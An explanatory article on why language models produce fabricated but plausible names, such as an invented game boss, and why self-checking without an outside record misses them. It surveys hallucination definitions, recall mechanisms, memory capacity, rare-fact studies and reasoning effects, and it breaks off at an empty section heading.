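# Why language models fabricate plausible names and why self-checking often misses them

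## What counts as a fabricated name

A fabricated name is one that a language model presents as real, or as part of a particular fictional work, when nothing in reality or in that work has that name. It is a kind of hallucination, the usual machine learning term for fluent output unsupported by whatever the model should have relied on. Models have fabricated names of people, species, bibliographic records and software libraries, and they are also prone to do so when discussing obscure works of fiction. These names are hard to spot because they have the right form, and a reader who does not know the subject has little reason to doubt them.

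Suppose that a made-up video game has exactly three bosses, the powerful enemies that a player must defeat to progress: Ashen Warden, Drowned Cantor and Pale Huntress. Someone asks a language model to name a boss from the game, and the model answers "Drowned Warden". Both words occur in genuine boss names, but no character in the game has this one, so the name has no referent, the thing that a name stands for. The game's script is an outside record, a source beyond the model that shows whether a name exists. The user did not paste the script into the question, and the model answered without it.

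### How a model produces a name

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The model computes the probabilities, the system draws one token from them (this is sampling), adds it to the text and starts again. In their example the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once "Charles" has joined the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next one. The probability of a whole answer y, made of T tokens, to a question x is the product of these steps:

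p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If each word of "Drowned Warden" is one token, the model first produces "Drowned", then "Warden" based on the question and "Drowned". The system never compares the finished name with a list of bosses. Chance also affects which tokens the model produces. Raising a setting called temperature evens out the probabilities, so rare tokens turn up more often. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links higher temperatures to more hallucination.

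The probabilities come from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and whatever it retains about games, novels or software is stored in those weights. Researchers call this store parametric memory. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network, so asking the model a question leaves this memory unchanged.

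A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions, so developers add post-training. They train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on human preferences, using a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Post-training also affects how often a model abstains, meaning it says that it does not know or that the thing asked about does not seem to exist.

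### Definitions that start from a source document

Whether "Drowned Warden" is a hallucination, and of which kind, depends on what we compare it with. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces an instrument for rating how reliable models seem to their users, notes that the usual taxonomies define each category by the relation between an output and a reference. The paper describes this as a limitation because a cautious falsehood that a reader discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. But whether a name is fabricated does depend on its relation to a reference, and most disagreement between the taxonomies is about which reference to use.

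In automatic summarisation, the choice of reference was easy because a summary can be checked against its article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries written by machines and one by a journalist. They asked trained annotators to mark every span in the summaries that the article did not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article did not contain.

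One example from Maynez and colleagues is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say he had held it. Another system's summary referred to a Conservative MP named "Zac Goldwin". No such MP exists, and they count the name as an extrinsic error. It is an early example of a fabricated name, with the correct first name and half of the correct surname. The same summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article does not mention the year.

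Intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations appeared in more than 70% of the summaries in the study, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. These rates are for summarisation systems from around 2020 and don't indicate how often a current model errs when answering a question.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the distinction to other tasks and gave it the form that later work usually cites. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says 2021. Extrinsic hallucination is output that the source can neither support nor contradict, such as a summary's claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article does not mention China. Ji and colleagues stress that extrinsic content is not always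 false, because it may come from correct knowledge outside the source.

An intrinsic error misuses the document's own material under the 2020 definition and contradicts the document under the later one. The two definitions usually classify an error the same way, but they can differ on names. Suppose a user pastes in a review of the game that mentions fights with Ashen Warden, Drowned Cantor and Pale Huntress, without stating that these are the only bosses. The user asks for a boss from the review, and the model answers "Drowned Warden". Both halves of the name come from the review, so the error is intrinsic by the 2020 definition. But the review doesn't rule out a fourth boss, so the error is extrinsic by the later definition. If the review stated that the game had only three bosses, the error would be intrinsic by both definitions.

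### Definitions for a question with no source

In the original case the user supplied only the question. Taken literally, Ji and colleagues' definition makes "Drowned Warden" an extrinsic hallucination, because the question neither supports the name nor rules it out. According to the same survey, though, question answering had no standard definition of hallucination yet, and research on it dealt mainly with intrinsic hallucination, treating world knowledge as the source. The game has three bosses, and none of them is a Drowned Warden, so under that approach the answer contradicts its source and is intrinsic. The literal reading is more useful for studying names because it separates errors that can be found by checking the prompt from those that can't.

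Extrinsic content may still be true, so a name must also be non-factual to count as fabricated. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, classifies invented expressions as extrinsic, non-factual hallucinations, meaning that the source does not support them and they are not valid in fact. "Drowned Warden" fits the same category because no game contains a boss by that name, just as no Persian speaker uses the invented idioms.

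Huang and colleagues judged the older scheme too narrow for general-purpose models, which often work without any source text, so they made their main distinction between faithfulness and factuality hallucinations. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradicts itself. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. "Drowned Warden" follows the instruction and contradicts nothing in the prompt, so it is a factuality hallucination. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) puts invented bibliographic records in the same class.

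The next subdivision, between factual contradiction and factual fabrication, is less clear-cut. Huang and colleagues class entity errors, such as naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone, as contradictions. They class the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction as a fabrication. "Drowned Warden" resembles the tiger in that neither ever existed, which favours fabrication. But their definition of fabrication relies on claims being unverifiable, and anyone with the game's script can check its list of bosses and refute this answer as easily as the Edison claim, so either label could apply. For names, whether the name refers to anything seems a better dividing line. If the final boss were Pale Huntress, answering "Ashen Warden" would be an entity error, because that boss exists, while "Drowned Warden" would be a fabrication whatever the question.

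In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue against including real-world truth in the definition of hallucination. They define intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. If the same model describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, it hallucinates.

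By this standard, "Drowned Warden" is an extrinsic hallucination only if nothing in the training data supports it. If a careless fan had written the name on a forum and the page had entered the training data, Bang and colleagues would class the model's answer as a factual error inherited from its sources, not a hallucination. The name would still refer to nothing in the game. Whether a name is fabricated is therefore a separate question from whether it is a hallucination in the HalluLens sense, although the answers will usually coincide.

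The definition is hard to apply directly because few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use two substitutes. The first is Wikipedia, which they assume the major models have trained on. They generated 5,000 short questions from its pages and measured how often each model was wrong when it attempted an answer. GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of its attempts and declined about 4% of the questions. Llama 3.1 405B was wrong on 27% of its attempts but declined 57% of the questions. Both models date from 2024, so their exact scores matter less now, but they show that a model can lower its rate of false answers by attempting fewer questions.

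Their second substitute is a set of names that should appear in no training data. For animals, plants and medicines, they mix parts of existing names, then prompt the model for information about, for example, the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. "Drowned Warden" is put together in a similar way, but in the game the model supplies the name itself, while in this test the user supplies the false name and the model has to reject it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), who reuse the test in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out that it measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can reject a false premise, but only indirect evidence about the names it would produce on its own.

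### Naming the reference openly

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all these definitions share one structure and differ in settings that their users leave unstated. They ask researchers to specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which determines what part of that world the model can access; and a conflict policy, which determines what to do when sources disagree. Together, these settings assign each claim c in an answer to a question x a value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. An answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is assigned false.

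Some persistent disputes about what counts as a hallucination arise because researchers use different conflict policies, meaning they rank the prompt and the real world differently when the two disagree. In the paper's opening example, a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher working on general questions might call it correct.

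The view can be empty, as it is for the game. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that has no documents to consult and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the answer is false according to the official record, even though the model had no access to that record. For "Drowned Warden", the reference world is the game as released, the view contains nothing about its bosses, and the policy ranks the game above the model's memory. The claim that Drowned Warden is a boss is therefore false, and the answer is a hallucination.

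The choice of reference world can reverse the verdict on a claim. Liu and colleagues also discuss Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. Their model has a retrieved document saying that Freedonia has no real capital, but it answers that the capital is Freedstadt. They mark this answer as false because the document has priority, and they mark the model's further claim that Freedonia has two million inhabitants as unknown. If they had used the film as the reference world, they would have had to check both claims against it. The completeness of the source also matters. If a fan page listed two of the game's bosses but was not presented as complete, "Drowned Warden" would be unknown, and an unknown claim does not meet the formal test for hallucination.

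Liu and colleagues define "hallucination" in two ways that are in some tension. Their formal test examines only the claims in the output. Elsewhere they reserve the word for errors that arise from a wrong internal picture of the world, and exclude cases in which a model has some indication of its own uncertainty but training has rewarded confident answers. "Drowned Warden" is a hallucination under the formal test in either case, but nobody could apply the narrower definition without first examining the network's internal activity. The output test is the practical one for names because it leaves the cause of the error open for investigation.

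In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to small simulated maps, chess positions and command-line sessions. The program that runs each world tracks its state, so it can mark an answer false without a human judge. On the maps, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about things directly in view and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect. These percentages do not apply to recalled names, because the models in this test receive observations of the world, while the model in the boss example receives none. The marking method still applies, since a released game is also a closed world whose files determine which characters it has.

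The table shows each scheme applied to "Drowned Warden", first with the question alone and then with a prompt that lists all three bosses.

| Scheme | Reference | Bare question | Full list in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | The source document | No verdict, as there is no document | Intrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | The source, or world knowledge in question answering | Extrinsic; intrinsic if world knowledge is the source | Intrinsic |
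| Huang and colleagues | Real-world facts, or the user's input | Factuality error: fabrication, arguably contradiction | Also a faithfulness error, by contradicting the context |
| Bang and colleagues | The training data, or the input | Extrinsic, unless the training data support the name | Intrinsic |
| Liu and colleagues | A reference world stated in advance | Hallucination, if that world is the released game | Hallucination |

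The schemes come close to agreeing once the list is in the prompt. Most of their differences concern the bare question.

### How a fictional name can be true or false

No creature called Ashen Warden has ever existed either, so why is one answer right and the other wrong? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) illustrates the puzzle with the sentence "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective". The sentence is not true as a claim about real detectives, but it correctly answers the quiz question "Who was Sherlock Holmes?", and "a plodding policeman" would be wrong. One promising explanation is that people hear the sentence as short for a longer one that begins "In the Holmes stories".

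Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treats that opening phrase as a logical operator that speakers may say or leave implicit. On one version of the analysis, "in the fiction f, A" means that A is true in the possible worlds where someone tells f as known fact and that are otherwise most like ours. The corresponding worlds for the invented game contain an Ashen Warden because the game's story requires one. They contain no Drowned Warden, because the story doesn't require one and an extra monster would make them less like ours for no reason. Philosophers still dispute whether fictional characters exist in some special sense, but a quiz about the game doesn't depend on the answer, because its questions carry the implicit prefix "in this game".

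The prefix also ties the claim to ordinary evidence. *About the Unreal* (2025) points out that "Superman is strong" has to be related to the fiction, but it is true in the actual world that certain publications describe a character of that name as strong. Similarly, it is a fact about real computer files that the game contains a character called Ashen Warden. A claim that a software package exists doesn't need the prefix, because a package registry either lists the name or does not.

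Not every question about a fiction has such an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018), the Holmes stories never reveal whether Holmes is left-handed, and they are inconsistent about which shoulder Dr Watson injured in the war. In the vocabulary of reference worlds, the first detail is unknown and the second requires a conflict policy. A boss's name rarely raises either problem once we specify the version of the game. A character who appears only in an early draft or a fan's modification is not in the released game.

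Some researchers deliberately leave out the prefix "in this fiction". *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about fictional things as neither true nor false, because those things don't exist in the real world. Its fictional medical statements use drug and disease pairs for which the source describes a treatment, so many of them would be true with the prefix. That labelling suits an experiment on real-world truth, but it would be useless for judging statements about the game, since "Ashen Warden is a boss" and "Drowned Warden is a boss" would receive the same label.

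### Why rereading the prompt cannot expose the error

Some fabricated names can be detected just by checking the input. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent that receives a web page's code and an instruction to click its "Submit" button. The page has one button with the identifier "confirm-btn" and another with "cancel-btn", but the agent tries to click "submit-btn". Like "Drowned Warden", that name is plausible but refers to nothing, though here the model already has the code that shows the name is wrong.

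Rereading a source helps less when the source is incomplete. A reader who returned to the article about Zac Goldsmith would find no mention of Zac Goldwin or 2016 and might strike out both, although the date is correct. Comparing a claim with a source shows whether the source supports it, but a lack of support implies that the claim is false only when the source is complete on that point. Some benchmarks are meant to measure support. In one of the data sets that Agnimo and colleagues use, a factually correct statement still counts as hallucinated if the supplied context does not support it.

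"Ashen Warden" and "Drowned Warden" are equally plausible answers to the question "Name a boss from this game". Both are relevant and have the form of a boss's name, and the prompt contains no evidence for either. To accept one and reject the other, a check needs information from the model's parametric memory or from an outside record such as the game's script. A model that rereads its own answer without the script has only its parametric memory, which is also what produced "Drowned Warden".

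## How a model stores a name and what survives when recall is weak

A question about the game's bosses gives the model two clues, the game's title and the word "boss". Researchers who study factual recall call the title the subject, what is being asked about it the relation, and the answer the attribute. Several groups have traced how a network gets from the subject and relation to the attribute. They used well-documented subjects, not little-known games, but their results help to explain why a wrong answer can still be of the right kind.

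### From the question to the answer

Most large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its representation, which every layer updates using two components. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately, and researchers often compare it to a lookup table filled in by training. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's representation.

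*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"), and found three steps in how the models produce the answer.

In the first step, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the representation of its last token. To see what a representation contained, the researchers converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of a subject's 50 top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off a run of early MLPs cut this share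 by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation reaches the final token. When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but the drop came in later layers, so the relation seems to arrive before information about the subject.

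In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the attribute from the enriched subject. For 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the final token. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads were selecting it from many other associations.

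Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide the same route into enrichment in the early layers, transport to the final token in the middle layers and extraction in the upper layers. They also found that some false answers follow this route, whereas Geva and colleagues had examined only correct ones. How much each component contributes to recall varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models, but found the associations concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family.

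Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) made a larger revision in *Summing Up The Facts*, finding that the model adds up several unselective signals. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the subject and promote things associated with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Relation heads respond to "is in the country of" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. Other heads do both, and MLPs also promote many answers that fit the relation. Italy gets the highest total because signals from both the subject and the relation promote it.

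These signals can promote the wrong answer. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads, however, barely depend on the subject. On average, patching other activity into the strongest of them did not reduce performance. But the prompts were handwritten, and the researchers kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

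### How much a network can hold

A network has a fixed number of weights, or parameters, so its storage is limited. Researchers measure the stored information in bits. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits, so a two-word boss name would take 20 bits if each word came from a list of 1,024 suitable words. Recording which of 16 genres the game belongs to would take only 4 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a birth city was one of 200, or about 7.6 bits. They calculated the minimum number of bits each model would need to store the facts as accurately as it did, then divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it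 appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw memory instead. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. If the trained model allows a shorter description of the sequences, the saving must come from memory:

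bits memorised = bits needed to describe the data − bits needed when the model is available

The saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the average only from about 3.5 to 3.8. In a third test, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.78 bits per parameter from transformers that had to memorise random labels. It describes its totals as amounts the models achieved, not as upper limits.

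These estimates cover facts a model can reproduce, arbitrary strings and arbitrary labels, so we can't use any of them to calculate how many boss names a commercial model holds. For a little-known game, I expect low exposure to limit recall more than storage capacity does, because its bosses may appear on only a few web pages.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text in the training data reduces a model's capacity to store useful facts, especially facts that appear less often. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, this capacity fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Adding a marker, much like a website's name, to the start of all the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

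Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise specifics until their capacity fills up, then shift towards general patterns. The way fantasy games name their bosses is one such pattern, because it helps predict text about many games, whereas the name "Drowned Cantor" helps only with text about one.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

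Exposure appears to improve recall, not just correlate with it. Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what remained. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had had many relevant documents. Questions with few relevant documents weren't inherently harder, since human annotators who could read the background text did best on them.

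Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for exposure. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, GPT-3 and two much smaller models all scored between 15% and 19%, so size hardly helped. For some relations, models could guess the answer without having stored the fact. They used clues in a person's name to guess nationality, and often gave the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour.

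These models are old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. In Cheang and colleagues' test, LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from 2024, answered 5% of questions correctly in the lowest popularity group and 52% in the highest.

The likely reason for the errors has changed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from recall. The storage test gave the model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing part, by continuing the text or by answering a question. The recall test asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, one direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass the recall test, a model had to answer all four correctly in more than half of its gradable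 attempts.

By these tests, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Leading models could also often recognise an answer in a multiple-choice list when they had failed to produce it themselves. Larger size mainly helped models store facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

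Current models probably lack many obscure facts altogether, so help with recall would not be enough. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a forum thread about a forgotten game. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested more obscure material, including the research fields of computer scientists with few citations. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and Li ran 201 models on the 1,311 that passed a check for ambiguity. In the most obscure tier, median accuracy was about 8%, and the best models reached only 22% to 28%.

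Li assigned questions to tiers partly by which reference models could answer them, so some of the decline in accuracy from tier to tier is built in. The effect of size is more informative. Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Newer models were not significantly better than older ones of the same size, although progress on reasoning benchmarks has been rapid. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact.

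The network could therefore give a wrong boss name like "Drowned Warden" either because it never stored the right one or because it stored the name and failed to recall it, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Kinds of answer come before individual facts

A model can produce the right kind of answer even when it can't recall the right one, partly because of how it is trained. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a 44-million-parameter model as it learned the biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model with sentence patterns it hadn't seen for that person, so memorizing sentences word for word didn't help.

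Learning went through three phases. The model first quickly learned the overall statistics of each attribute, such as which universities exist in the data and how common they are. It could then name a university where one was needed, but its choice had nothing to do with the person. Next, its performance stayed flat for a time almost proportional to the number of people. In the third phase, it gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom.

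During the plateau, the model was still developing the attention routes that connect a person's name to the position where the answer goes. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, it disappeared.

They also showed the model 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best way to predict a stranger's university is to give each university a probability that matches how common it is. The model did roughly this at first, but shortly after the plateau, as it began to learn about the people in its data, it started making overconfident and wrong predictions about strangers. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so lower confidence was some evidence of an error.

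Models only partly learned the people they saw less often in training. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared more often than the rest. The model learned the celebrities' attributes but was right only about half the time about everyone else. Further training on new people then quickly damaged what the model had learned, but further training on the less frequent people from the original data did not.

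The experiment is much simpler than real pretraining. Every fictional person has the same six attributes, and the model chooses each value from a fixed list, so it can assign the wrong employer but has little chance to make one up. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the order of learning but weaker evidence about invented names.

### Low-fidelity recall

When recall is weak, a model recovers the kind and style of a name but not the exact name. It may recover that the game is a dark fantasy, that its bosses have two-word names with a mournful adjective, and that the question calls for an enemy. Many other games reinforce these features, and each feature takes few bits to store, but those games don't reinforce the exact pairing of "Drowned" with "Cantor".

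A small calculation shows how adding up signals could produce this result. Suppose that the model has already produced "Drowned" and must choose the next word. Each candidate has a score s, and its probability is proportional to eˢ. The relation, together with the general style of such names, adds 4 to the scores of "Cantor", "Warden" and "King", and nothing to "Table". If the model recalls the game well, the subject adds another 3 to "Cantor". If recall is weak, the subject adds only 0.2. With these invented numbers, the probabilities are:

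| Next word | Strong recall | Weak recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor | 91% | 38% |
| Warden | 4.5% | 31% |
| King | 4.5% | 31% |
| Table | 0.1% | 0.6% |

When recall is weak, the model gives a wrong name more than 60% of the time, but almost every wrong name sounds like a boss's name. The correct word, "Cantor", is still the most likely choice, so a model that always picked the top-ranked word would get this name right. But if "Warden" were common enough in similar games to score 4.5 instead of 4, it would beat "Cantor", which scores 4.2, and even that model would answer "Drowned Warden".

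Li describes a real case involving Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have idiosyncratic titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented challenge names when asked about it. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 genuine titles from the 2023 contest. This is an anecdote about two different models, but GPT-4o had clearly retained the subject and the kind of answer needed without the actual titles.

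Research supports parts of this explanation. Chughtai and colleagues observed that relation heads promote answers of the right kind almost regardless of the subject. Zucchet and colleagues observed a model learning the general distribution of answers before it learned individual facts. The effect of exposure on accuracy is also well established.

Applying these findings to "Drowned Warden" is an inference. The recall studies used short factual prompts and mostly looked at the first token of an answer, which may be only part of a name. None of them separated genre, naming style and role inside a network to check which survived when a character's name was lost. They also didn't test whether the leading models of 2026 add up signals the way a 2.8-billion-parameter model does. I think low-fidelity recall is the most natural reading of the evidence, but a direct test would need games whose coverage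 in the training data is known.

### Thinking before answering

Many current models can generate reasoning before they answer. This is obviously useful in mathematics, but it is less clear why it should help with recalling a boss's name, where there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning turned on and off, using two sets of 1,000 questions that mostly asked for a single fact. Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

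Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more when k was large. For Qwen3-32B on the harder set, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Reasoning therefore made some correct answers reachable that had been almost unreachable before. Pass@100 is a generous measure, though, since a user normally sees one answer and couldn't tell which of 100 was right.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the harder set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and results on the harder set declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

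The content of the reasoning also mattered. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that gave away the answer and supplied the remaining facts to the model with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When they instead supplied meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped more than filler of similar length, an effect they call factual priming.

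Priming can mislead if the recalled facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check each fact in the reasoning. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions might cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. This is still a correlation, because an early mistake in an attempt could lead to both the false fact and the wrong answer.

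Keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy on the harder set from 27.9% to 31.3%. That improvement relies on web search, so it doesn't show that a model could filter its own reasoning equally well.

The benefit of reasoning also depends on what the network has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not directly recall, compared with at most 20% of facts that failed the storage test. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of only 2.3 points, with no benefit in the most obscure tier. Some models did worse with reasoning, largely because they declined more questions.

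A model may fail to recall some facts it has stored when it reasons in its default way. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on trivia and found that the models reasoned best for recall only when the prompt told them to think step by step. The researchers also showed that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can improve this reasoning.

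Recalling the game's setting or its other enemies may help the network retrieve the name "Drowned Cantor" if it has stored it. Otherwise, those details may only give it more to base a plausible guess on.

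## How a fabricated name is assembled and how close it comes to real ones

A model that retains the style of a game's names but not the names still has to produce specific words. It often combines genuine words from the game into a name that doesn't exist, such as "Drowned Warden". How often this happens depends on how many combinations are possible and how many of those are real.

### Nine names from six words

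The made-up game's bosses supply three first words and three second words. Together these can form nine names, three of which belong to bosses.

| | Warden | Cantor | Huntress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashen | real | false | false |
| Drowned | false | real | false |
| Pale | false | false | real |

Suppose that the model remembers all six words and which ones come first, and that it retrieves a correct pairing with probability λ. Otherwise it joins a first word and a second word at random, and six of the nine possible results are false. The chance of a false name is therefore:

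P(false name) = (1 − λ) × 6/9

The model gives a false name 67% of the time when λ is 0, 33% when λ is 0.5 and 7% when λ is 0.9. At λ = 0 it still names a real boss by luck one time in three, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recalled the name. At λ = 0.5, a quarter of the correct answers are combinations that happen to be right.

A random combination is less likely to be a real name when there are more bosses. With n bosses whose names share no words, there are n² combinations, of which n are real names, so the chance of a false name is (1 − λ) × (1 − 1/n). For ten bosses and λ = 0.5, that is 45%.

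The calculation unrealistically assumes that all nine combinations are equally likely when retrieval fails. A model may be more likely to produce words that are common in similar games, or it may use a word such as "King" that isn't in any boss's name in this game. If it always produced "Drowned Warden" when retrieval failed, it would be wrong with probability 1 − λ and would make the same mistake every time.

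It also treats a name as a single draw, but a model produces a name one token at a time. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured where in an answer a model is least certain, using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B answered trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards. The researchers describe a two-step process in which the model selects an answer with its first token, then completes it, strongly constrained by that start.

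To test how much an answer depends on its first token, they supplied the correct one and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. The correct first token helped most when the model had already ranked it near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which it had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

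The correct token also reveals part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the result suggests how a wrong start could lead to a fabricated name. A model that begins with "Drowned" can still complete the name with "Cantor". No boss in the game has a name beginning with "Frozen", but a model that starts with that word will probably still add a plausible second one.

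The same formula applies when the model produces a name in two steps. Suppose it always starts with one of the three genuine first words, then retrieves the matching second word with probability λ and otherwise picks any of the three second words at random. It gives a false name with probability (1 − λ) × 2/3.

### Misspelling, recombination and transfer

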